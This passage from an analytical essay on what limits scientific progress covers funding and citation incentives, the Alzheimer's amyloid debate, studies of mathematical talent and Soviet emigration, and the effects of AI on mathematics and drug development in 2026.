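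The researchers reduced this problem by using each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance that HHMI would have appointed them. They then gave more weight to prizewinners with a high chance, who are a better guide to what HHMI's investigators would have done without the appointment. The researchers also compared each group's output before and after the appointments, so a lasting difference in talent between the groups would not by itself appear as an effect.

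An HHMI appointment led to an estimated 39 percent more papers, and 96 percent more papers among the most-cited 1 percent. HHMI investigators also published more papers that did badly by their own earlier standards, and they moved further from their previous subjects. This is what we would expect if they were taking more risks.

But the weighting can only adjust for differences that appear in the data. HHMI's judges may have seen, perhaps from unpublished results, that some candidates were about to do something important. The appointments also brought generous budgets and prestige, and other scientists may cite a paper more readily when its author is well known. So the estimate combines the effects of freedom, money and reputation, and perhaps some remaining difference in ability. It also applies to a very select group, and the same terms might do less for an average scientist.

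### Citations and crowded fields

Scientists under ordinary funding rules may choose safe projects because universities and funders judge them by how often others cite their work. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, blame this practice for the slowdown in science. A new idea usually needs a period of exploration in which many projects fail, and scientists who depend on citations have good reason to leave that work to others. They argue that the growing emphasis on citations over the last fifty years has moved scientists towards small improvements to established ideas, leaving fewer new ideas to develop into breakthroughs.

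Their claim about the cause rests on a simple model, and their data show only that a paper's novelty and its influence differ, so a university that rewards one does not automatically reward the other. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an essay in Works in Progress, adds that citations may have become a worse measure once careers depended on them, because researchers learned to publish more by lowering their standards and exaggerating their results.

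In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) tested part of this argument with 857,025 papers on human genes. They measured a gene's importance by the number of diseases linked to it in studies that scan the whole genome, so the measure did not depend on the gene's popularity with scientists. Among genes of similar importance, papers on the less-studied ones received about 0.2 fewer citations a year, or about 7 percent of the average of 2.85. Scientists with less need to impress an employer, such as senior researchers and those in the NIH's own laboratories, tended to study genes that fewer others studied.

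A 7 percent penalty seems too small to keep many people away from an important gene. Lowery and colleagues also obtained a much larger but very imprecise estimate by comparing genes that have a close counterpart in mice, and so are easier to study, with genes that do not. Their model also suggests why abolishing citation rewards could backfire. If scientists earned credit only when a topic turned out to matter, some, or even all, might find research too risky and stop doing it.

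Another problem in large fields may be that nobody can read everything. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation was about 0.25 when a subject published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000.

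Chu and Evans offer two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of those papers and avoid ideas that do not fit. Second, new ideas compete with each other. In a small field, a good paper can spread gradually as readers notice it, and those that reached the top 0.1 percent typically took nine years. In the largest fields, papers that reached the top did so within a year, and the rest had little chance of doing so later.

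Adding researchers might therefore slow a field down, and one set of their estimates can be used to check this. They counted a paper as highly disruptive if it scored in the top 5 percent on the disruption index. Multiplying the share of such papers by the size of the field gives the number of highly disruptive papers.

| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
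|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field that published a hundred times as many papers produced only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. By this measure, research productivity fell about 15-fold, but the field did not slow down. The index has the faults described earlier, so the actual drop in productivity may be much smaller.

Fields have also aged as they have grown, and age could explain some of the pattern. A young field may try many approaches until it finds a productive one, and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out. A field can also progress while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology since 1982 describes a way to measure the amount of protein in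 a sample, and biologists have discovered much since then while still using that method.

Chu and Evans found that even veteran scientists cited famous papers more often as their fields grew, so the stubbornness of older scientists is not the full explanation. If attention is scarce, judging ideas is part of validation, and adding researchers without adding capacity to judge their ideas will help less than expected.

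### The amyloid hypothesis

Critics of established scientists often point to research on Alzheimer's disease. Clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta build up in patients' brains long before symptoms appear. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, holds that this build-up starts the disease and leads to the later damage. For most of the next three decades, it was the leading idea behind attempts to develop a treatment.

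In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT that Alzheimer's researchers who pursued alternatives to the amyloid hypothesis had struggled to win grants, publish papers and find jobs. They blamed the hypothesis's supporters, who reviewed much of their work. The neglected ideas included infections, inflammation and failures in how brain cells produce energy. In 2024 *Nature* retracted an influential 2006 paper on one form of amyloid because it contained manipulated images, and critics took this as further evidence that the field had been too easily convinced.

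Defenders reply that scientists concentrated on amyloid because the evidence supported it. Rare mutations in genes that help produce amyloid cause Alzheimer's at an early age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of one of these genes and usually develop the brain changes seen in Alzheimer's by middle age. A rare variant that reduces amyloid production protects carriers against the disease. None of this evidence depends on the retracted paper. Drug companies also had good reason to follow it, because projects with genetic support have had a better record.

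After many failures, two antibodies that remove amyloid each slowed the disease in a large trial published in 2023. The trials lasted about 18 months and measured decline on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning.

| Antibody | Patients | Decline on placebo | Decline on antibody | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 1.66 points | 1.21 points | 27% |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 2.42 points | 1.72 points | 29% |

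Scans showed swelling in the brain in about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent of those on donanemab, though most had no symptoms from it. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a benefit of about half a point.

The results are strong evidence that amyloid plays some part in the disease. But patients still got worse after the antibodies cleared most of the amyloid, so removing it is not enough once symptoms have begun. Defenders think doctors need to treat people earlier, while critics think other causes matter more. Trials in people without symptoms may settle this.

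Nobody knows what the field lost by concentrating on amyloid, because that depends on whether a neglected idea would have worked. One such idea is that herpes viruses contribute to the disease. In a trial of 120 patients with early Alzheimer's, reported in 2025, the antiviral drug valacyclovir did not help. As with the antibodies, the treatment may have come too late.

The dispute has lasted partly because testing an idea about Alzheimer's takes years and well over a thousand patients. Until the results arrive, funders have to rely on experts' opinions, and the most influential experts usually favour the leading theory. In fusion research, by contrast, the British team's temperature measurements quickly settled the doubts about the tokamak. Slow tests can therefore give established scientists more power, and a field with this problem may appear to need new institutions when a faster test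 would help just as much.

### Trials of grant allocation

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined renewal decisions for more than 100,000 R01 grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk by whether a grant's results were extreme, whether they were disruptive, whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work, and whether the work stood out from the rest of the field. By all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants markedly less often, even after adjustment for differences between scientists, institutions and grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

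The study was not a randomised experiment, so reviewers may have refused some of the grants for good reasons that the data do not record. It also begins with scientists who had already won a grant, so it does not show how the NIH treats risky first applications. In a proposal for Brookings (2023), Azoulay suggested studying that question with the NIH's records of rejected applications, and running four randomised trials of possible reforms to its peer review.

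Part of the penalty may come from how agencies combine reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments* points out that agencies usually take a simple average and that novel ideas rarely please every reviewer. Suppose three reviewers each give a safe proposal 7 out of 10, and give an unusual one 9, 9 and 2. The safe proposal wins with an average of 7 to 6.7, although two of the three reviewers preferred the unusual one. Active biomedical researchers who chose between proposals in an experiment did not go by the simple average.

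Some funders now choose among good proposals by lottery instead of ranking them. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants this way since 2022. According to *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* in Research Information, reviewers check that each application is good enough, and the Academy then draws the winners at random. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found that more people applied after the change, with a larger rise among Asian and British Asian applicants. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have caused part of the increase. The British Academy extended the trial partly because it did not yet know the long-term outcomes.

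A lottery also lets researchers measure what a grant achieves, because chance alone decides who wins. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013, and a study followed 88 of its applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won funding published 5% fewer papers than those who did not, but the effect of a grant could plausibly have been anything from a 33% reduction to a 39% increase. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre that the results were inconclusive.

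Trials of this size have almost no chance of detecting an effect on breakthroughs. If 44 winners each write 12 papers during the study, only about five of those 528 papers would normally be among the most-cited 1 percent, and even a doubling to ten could easily be luck. Randomisation removes the selection problem in the HHMI study, but a funder would need thousands of participants, or many years, to learn as much about important discoveries as that study did.

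### How much could institutions explain?

The largest of the better-supported estimates is the near-doubling of highly cited papers among HHMI's investigators. Outsiders' most-cited papers rose by 38 percent when a star died. Works in Progress cites studies in which applying for grants takes up nearly half of scientists' time, so abolishing that work could at most double the time they spend on research. If all three gains were real, independent and available to everyone, multiplying them would give

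2 × 1.4 × 2 = 5.6

That is a large gain, but it would only reduce the hundredfold decline in drugs per dollar to an 18-fold decline, which would still need explaining.

Even 5.6 is almost certainly too high. Only 1 percent of papers can be among the most-cited 1 percent, so not every scientist can write twice as many of them. Some of the gains also overlap, since HHMI's investigators presumably did better partly because they spent less time applying for grants. All of these estimates come from universities, whereas companies account for most of the spending behind Eroom's law. The studies do not measure companies' own institutional problems, such as the neglect of disease models.

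A bad institution also has to get worse to explain a decline. If reviewers were as cautious in 1960 as they are today, their caution would slow science in both periods without changing the trend. The use of citations and the size of fields have both grown, so they are better candidates than the influence of famous scientists, who have always existed. But nobody has shown that either caused a large fall in useful discoveries.

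A twofold loss of research productivity would still be worth correcting, since it equals the decline over nine years of Eroom's law. The average may also hide much greater losses in a few fields. If a field spends twenty years on a mistaken theory and its leaders turn away everyone with a better one, most of its work in those years is wasted. Such a case would barely change an average over thousands of subfields, and the Alzheimer's dispute shows how hard it is to recognise one even after decades of research.

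## Studies of ability among mathematicians

Pure mathematics avoids most of the obstacles that slowed drug and fusion research. Mathematicians need almost no equipment, and a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem more than 350 years old. Reviewers found a gap in his proof within months, and he needed about another year to repair it with Richard Taylor. If ability is the main limit on progress in any field, it should be the main limit in mathematics, where results are relatively easy to check.

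The history of mathematics gives this idea some support. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran describe how Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different areas, partly because of where a few exceptional people worked. From the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians at Moscow State University. One of its members, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem posed by David Hilbert and founded a new branch of topology. Americans did far less work in these areas, although they published about three times as many papers overall. Having many competent mathematicians did not make up for lacking Kolmogorov and Arnold, though the Americans may have found other good problems to work on.

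### What Olympiad scores predict

To measure the effect of ability more directly, Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants are under 20 and not yet at university. They attempt six problems worth seven points each, and the average score was 16 out of 42. Agarwal and Gaule matched the contestants to records of mathematics doctorates, papers and citations, and to lists of Fields medallists and speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where speaking is a major honour. They then estimated how later achievements varied with the score, adjusting for country and year.

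| Later achievement | Average for all contestants | Change for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point |
| Mathematics papers | 3.3 | +2.6% |
| Citations | 35 | +4.3% |
| Congress speaker | 0.9% | +0.12 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

Points on the two hardest problems predicted more than points on the others. For example, each point on those two predicted about twice as large an increase in the probability of speaking at the Congress, though that difference could be due to chance.

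Part of the link between scores and papers comes from who stayed in mathematics, because contestants who left for other careers count as having written no papers. But among people who took a doctorate, medallists still published more and received more citations on average than graduates of the ten leading programmes, and gold medallists did best. The gap was much wider for Congress invitations and Fields Medals. The fifty-fold advantage in Fields Medals mentioned at the start is based on fewer than ten people, or 0.2 percent of the contestants, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower. Former contestants were again among the four winners in 2026, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026).

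A high score might help a career even if it did not reflect ability, for instance by impressing a university. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cutoffs. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. Contestants on either side of a cutoff should be almost equally able, so any sharp difference in their careers would probably come from the medal. A better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points. The estimated effect on the number of papers was also close to zero but even less certain. Medals therefore do not seem to explain much of the pattern, though a moderate effect is possible. The comparison also cannot measure other benefits of a high score, such as greater confidence.

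Ability is harder to separate from training. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean how well someone solves problems as a teenager, whether through natural ability, practice or both. An Olympiad also tests only part of what a mathematician does. Its problems have known solutions that a contestant can find in a few hours, while researchers choose their own questions and may work on one for years. Some people become excellent mathematicians without doing well in competitions.

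### Talented people from poorer countries

About 26 percent of contestants from rich countries earned a mathematics doctorate, and contestants from low-income countries with the same score were 15 percentage points less likely to do so. They also produced roughly 29 percent fewer papers and received roughly 43 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34 and 56 percent, which are differences in logarithms. Contestants from middle-income countries also produced less, but the gaps were smaller.

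The cause is uncertain. Poorer countries have weaker universities, and talented people there may need a better-paid career. Some may enter competitions mainly to win a university place. Contestants from low-income countries were no more likely to work in other academic subjects, and there was no clear sign that they had moved into industry instead.

If contestants from poorer countries had produced as much as equally high scorers from rich ones, all contestants combined would have published about 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations. The loss may be greater among people who never reach a competition. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but won 64 percent of the gold medals, though this comparison exaggerates the gap because each country can send only six contestants, whatever its population.

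The calculation also assumes that the additional mathematicians would find jobs and readers without taking them from anyone else. The collapse of the Soviet Union tested that assumption.

### The arrival of Soviet mathematicians

For most of the Soviet period, the country's mathematicians had little contact with the West. The authorities opened their foreign letters, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish abroad. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, including 336 who went to the United States. The 336 were established and unusually productive researchers. Between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for American mathematicians who had been active before 1990. Part of that gap arises because Borjas and Doran could identify only emigrants who kept publishing, while their American group included people who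 had stopped. But before leaving, the emigrants had already published more than twice as many papers as the Americans.

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States affected some fields much more than others. In the 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 on statistics. After 1992, the newcomers' output in the United States rose to about 12 percent of other established mathematicians' output in the ten most Soviet-dominated fields, but stayed below 4 percent in the ten most American-dominated fields.

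Borjas and Doran measured how far each American's earlier work overlapped with Soviet mathematics. One of their indices amounts to the sum, across fields, of the smaller of the American and Soviet shares of papers. Suppose an American had written 60 percent of his papers on differential equations and 40 percent on statistics, while the Soviet shares were 20 percent and 1 percent. His overlap would be 0.20 + 0.01, or 0.21. They also calculated the correlation between the two sets of shares. They compared how the output of Americans with high and low overlap changed after 1992. Almost nobody had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so the Americans could not have chosen their fields with the newcomers in mind.

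Americans whose fields overlapped with Soviet research published less after the Soviets arrived. The estimates imply that a mathematician whose work correlated perfectly with Soviet research would write 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose work was uncorrelated with it. That is about a third of the American average, but perfect correlation is an extreme case, since the highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63.

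Among the quarter of American mathematicians with the most overlap, the number of papers in the top 5 percent by citations also fell, by about 15 percent. Those who wrote papers with an emigrant avoided this fall but did not improve on their earlier record. People in overlapping fields also became more likely to stop publishing, especially if they were less than ten years into their careers.

To see whether American mathematics as a whole gained, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers the existing mathematicians would have written without the newcomers. They used one method for the years up to 1999 and another for the whole period.

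| Papers a year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from existing Americans without the newcomers | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Actually written by existing Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Written by Soviet emigrants in the US | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total | 9,245 | 7,831 |

Both totals differ from the expected number by no more than chance could explain. But the short-run figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the newcomers' papers simply added to what Americans would have written anyway. For the longer period, the estimated gain is 284 papers a year, with a margin of error of about 326, which is consistent both with no gain and with all 433 of the newcomers' papers being additions.

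The short-run estimate has a different weakness. It projects careers from their pre-1992 course, so the effects attributed to the newcomers could include those of anything else that reduced output in the 1990s. Federal support for university mathematics, for example, fell slightly after inflation. But a general decline does not fit the pattern well, because the Americans with the most overlap published about 1,050 fewer papers a year than expected, while those with the least published about 350 more.

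### Jobs and attention

The study suggests that even mathematicians compete for resources that do not grow when more talented people arrive. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all refused. Universities that hired the newcomers therefore had fewer posts for young Americans, some of whom moved to institutions with heavier teaching loads or left research.

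Mathematicians' attention was also scarce. A proof is of little use to other mathematicians until someone takes the time to understand it and connect it with existing work. English translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades, but Americans seem to have read little of them. The share of American citations to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990, and citations of older Soviet papers also rose. Checking a proof may take much less work than finding one, but a whole field can still need a lot of expert time to absorb it.

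Borjas and Doran found signs of both kinds of competition when they compared countries. Mathematicians in overlapping fields lost more output where many emigrants had settled, which suggests competition for jobs. They also lost more where they published in the same journals as the rest of the world, which suggests competition for space and readers. These comparisons cover at most 26 countries, so they provide weaker evidence than the data on individual Americans.

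*Which Peers Matter* (Borjas and Doran, 2014) also examines mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. It estimates that they published about 7 percent more papers a year when another 10 percent of the mathematicians working on their topics emigrated. Losing an average co-author made no consistent difference, but among the 5 percent of mathematicians with the best collaborators, output fell by 8 percent for every 10 percent of their collaborators who left. Exceptional people therefore seem to help those who work directly with them, even while they make it harder for others in the same field to find jobs and readers.

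A count of papers may miss much of what the newcomers contributed, because journals have limited space and better papers may replace weaker ones without changing the total. In 1990 Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, and then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. If help like this led to a few important theorems, mathematics could have gained a great deal while the number of papers stayed the same. Citations might reveal some of that gain. They were about 4 percent higher than expected, but the margin of error was about 12 percent.

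*Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) found clearer benefits from the collapse of the Soviet Union. Research teams grew most in the areas of mathematics where the Soviets had been strongest. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis interpret this as a sign that new knowledge makes collaboration more valuable, which fits Jones's burden of knowledge. The growth in team size suggests that mathematicians were using the Soviet ideas, but larger teams do not necessarily mean faster progress.

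*International mobility of inventors and innovation* (2024) compares American cities and technologies and finds that American inventors obtained more patents after inventors from the former Soviet Union arrived. One possible reason for the contrast with mathematicians is that a company can hire more people when new ideas make hiring profitable, while a mathematics department usually has a fixed number of posts. Patent offices also have no equivalent of a journal's page limit.

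### Mathematicians dismissed by the Nazis

Nazi Germany dismissed about 18 percent of its mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, including some of the most eminent, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to study how the quality of a department affected its doctoral students. Universities usually attract good students and good professors together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but the dismissals changed the professors for reasons unrelated to the students.

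An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors had large effects:

| Outcome for a doctoral student in mathematics | Effect |
|---|---|
| Publishing the dissertation in a top journal | +13 percentage points |
| Becoming a full professor | +10 percentage points |
| Receiving any citations for later work | +16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | +6.3 |

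Students who lost highly cited supervisors suffered most. Able mathematicians therefore contribute through their students as well as their own theorems, and losing them may affect a country for a generation. The Soviet case is less clear. Students of the emigrants published more than other students at the same universities, but students of Americans in overlapping fields published less, and Borjas and Doran estimate that the net effect was probably negative.

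The losses affected established researchers differently. *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians, found that the quality of a professor's local colleagues did not affect the professor's own output. The quality of co-authors did affect it, wherever they worked. These findings are compatible with the lasting damage that Waldinger later found in whole science departments, because a department that loses its best people and cannot find equally good replacements can produce less even if everyone who remains works as well as before.

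That damage also measures the loss to German departments rather than to the world, because many dismissed scientists continued their careers abroad. Mathematicians could presumably do so more easily than laboratory scientists, since they needed little equipment.

### The top of the ability range

Small differences in ability seem to matter even among exceptional people. Every Olympiad contestant had come through a national selection, yet higher scorers went on to achieve substantially more. Averages for the very highest scorers are erratic because there were so few of them, but there is no obvious score above which achievement levels off.

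This evidence is stronger on who succeeds than on how fast mathematics advances. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years, so if twice as many people of Olympiad gold-medal standard became mathematicians, each would have a smaller chance of winning one. Papers and citations are less strictly limited, but the Soviet case suggests that more of them for one person can mean fewer for another. The Olympiad results show that the ablest people are much more likely to make the advances that mathematicians value most, but not how many of those advances someone else would have made a few years later.

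The studies also cover only people within the existing range of human ability. An Olympiad score cannot exceed 42, so the test does not distinguish between contestants who solve every problem. The Soviet emigrants and the dismissed German professors included some of the best mathematicians of their time, but their new colleagues and former students had worked with people of similar ability before. Predictions about much abler people therefore extrapolate beyond the data. Such people might solve the same kinds of problem somewhat faster, or they might solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for a century. The studies cannot distinguish between these possibilities, although AI systems have recently begun to provide a different kind of evidence.

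## What AI added to mathematics and to drug development

The 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States arrived over several years. By contrast, in September 2026 OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on one mathematical problem for less than four days. Drug companies also use AI to choose disease targets and design molecules. Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, while drug researchers must wait years for results from patients. If slow testing holds drug research back, AI should have sped up mathematics much more than drug development.

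### Famous problems solved in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Damon Binder, posting as djbinder, 2026) ranks the open problems of mathematics by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025, when they averaged less than one a year and never resolved more than four in a year.

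According to figures from Binder in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88, and people alone resolved seven. The same article estimates that the last six months of progress equaled about 25 years of ordinary research, which would be a fiftyfold acceleration. Amodei forecast a tenfold acceleration for biology.

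The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

Mentions in papers measure how much attention a problem gets, which is only a rough guide to its importance. AI companies also have reason to choose famous problems for publicity, so the ranking may exaggerate how much mathematics as a whole has sped up. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, concluded that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but that its value was hard to measure. In some areas the number of new papers posted online had doubled in less than a year. The note's section on computer security shows that the number of discoveries can rise much faster than their importance. AI helped people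 find more software flaws in 2026, but serious flaws generally showed less acceleration than minor ones, and the number that attackers were known to exploit grew much more slowly than the number on record.

Solving problems this quickly may also use them up. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, warned in September that good open problems could become scarce, even though the supply of questions is unlimited. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean running short of drinking water. For example, nobody has calculated the digit of pi at some extremely distant position, but doing so would teach mathematicians nothing. A good problem is hard enough to require a new idea and close enough to existing knowledge for that idea to be useful elsewhere. If AI solves such problems faster than anyone can think of new ones, mathematics will reach its own version of the harder frontier in years rather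 than generations.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The problem OpenAI gave to its 10,000 agents concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Given a fluid's velocity at every point, the equations determine how that velocity changes under the fluid's own motion, its pressure, its stickiness and any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere in the fluid becomes infinite after a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would show that the equations sometimes fail to describe nature. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a solution.

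The official problem statement allows a proof of blowup to use an outside force, provided the force is smooth too. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing this approach. Their proofs of blowup for related equations relied on rough forces, which do not meet the prize's conditions, while OpenAI's proof uses a smooth force.

The agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). OpenAI then verified it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem with Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their progress, and that OpenAI denies this.

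Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. Nobody knows how that compares with a century of a mathematician's time, because much of the agents' work may have been repetition or dead ends. But no drug company could complete a century of clinical follow-up in a few days, however much it spent.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's own project also relied heavily on AI, and they made slow progress for most of a year. On 15 August they obtained a proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force. A computer had verified the proof a week later. They worked around the clock for two weeks to understand it and make it readable, but were still unhappy with the write-up when they published on 7 September.

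### More labour or better labour

The October release of AI-written mathematics, in which DeBardeleben counted 722 manuscripts, suggests that success often did not depend on a large team of agents trying more things than people have time to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 372 results in the release, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing power available to an ordinary paying customer. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, which rules out a team of 10,000 agents for each one.

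OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6 percent of the problems the model attempted. Ninety of the results concern problems ranked by AI among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal.

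Only 78 of the 372 results (21 percent) are counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. If AI mostly succeeded by searching through huge numbers of possibilities, it should be especially good at finding these, and their share should be higher. Binder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

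The timing also suggests that progress came from better models rather than from running more copies. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies could have run thousands of copies of those systems, and presumably some did. Solutions to many famous problems came about a year later, after the models had improved. As in the earlier argument about headcount, thousands of copies of a weaker system did not achieve what a more capable one soon did.

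But these systems are "more capable" in several ways. They have absorbed far more of the mathematical literature than any person could read, so they can apply a technique from one specialism to a problem in another without finding a colleague who knows it. Jones's burden-of-knowledge theory predicts that this breadth would help a great deal. They also work quickly and don't get bored. A person with much better judgement but an ordinary memory and working day might not have had the same success.

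### Reading becomes the slow part

Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation central to signal processing, but by far too little for any engineer to notice. Aaronson does not consider this a failing, because mathematics has always reached the rest of science indirectly, through people who understand a new idea and find other uses for it. On that view, most of the value of the 372 results depends on somebody understanding them, unless people are content to leave that to AI as well.

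Mathematicians have a lot to absorb, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone runs to tens of thousands of pages. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call a normal rate of correction for research mathematics. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42 percent of the results. The certificate confirms only that the proof establishes the statement entered into Lean, so a person who knows the subject should still check that this statement is the one mathematicians care about.

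Some mathematicians resent this work. The California Institute of Technology was due to host an event in October 2026 where participants would try to solve research problems by prompting AI systems, with $2 million of credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Opponents of the event complained in *Open Letter about the Mathathon* that mathematicians have to verify, explain and sometimes refute AI-generated results without pay or recognition.

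For 2027, the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list shows 1,665. If three of the programme committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have to read about 50 papers, compared with about 24 at the earlier level of submissions.

In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. Its new rules are therefore meant to test the authors as well as their theorems. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject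 a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Ten years ago, a correct proof of an important theorem would have been strong evidence that its authors understood it, but the committee no longer assumes they do.

Other conferences have had similar increases. The committee reports that submissions rose by 50 percent in a year at SODA, a conference on algorithms, and by 66 percent at ITCS, another theory conference. Submissions to ICLR, which covers machine learning, tripled from 20,000 to 60,000, but that doesn't show whether the field is advancing three times as fast.

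AI may relieve some of the pressure it has put on reviewers. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that papers done almost entirely by AI and good enough for major conferences are becoming more common, but that AI tools can also make reviewing faster and better. STOC lets its reviewers use these tools, and it made submissions public partly to allow this without breaking confidentiality. The tools can catch errors and find earlier work. It is harder to have AI decide which of 1,665 papers deserve other people's attention, because that depends on what those people want to understand.

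Borjas and Doran found that mathematicians' attention was already scarce in the 1990s, but the shortage mattered less then because theorems were scarce too.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

Drug researchers have no equivalent of Lean. An AI system can propose a molecule in an afternoon, but a company then has to make it, test it on cells and animals, and take it through three phases of human trials. The first mainly tests safety, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third is meant to prove its effect in a large group.

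A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in clinical trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed the first phase, 21 had succeeded, or 88 percent, compared with a historical range of 40 to 65 percent. Of the ten that had completed the second phase, four had succeeded, about the usual rate. With so few trials, the true second-phase success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

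If those rates hold, AI is helping chemists design molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well, but it has not yet been shown to predict which molecules will treat a disease. If later success rates stay the same, the higher pass rate in the first phase would still increase approvals per candidate by roughly 33 to 100 percent. The gain per dollar would be smaller, because more candidates would go on to fail in the larger, more expensive later trials.

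The best-known example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. The biotech company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. The company had a candidate ready for formal safety tests about 18 months after starting the project, a stage that usually takes several years to reach.

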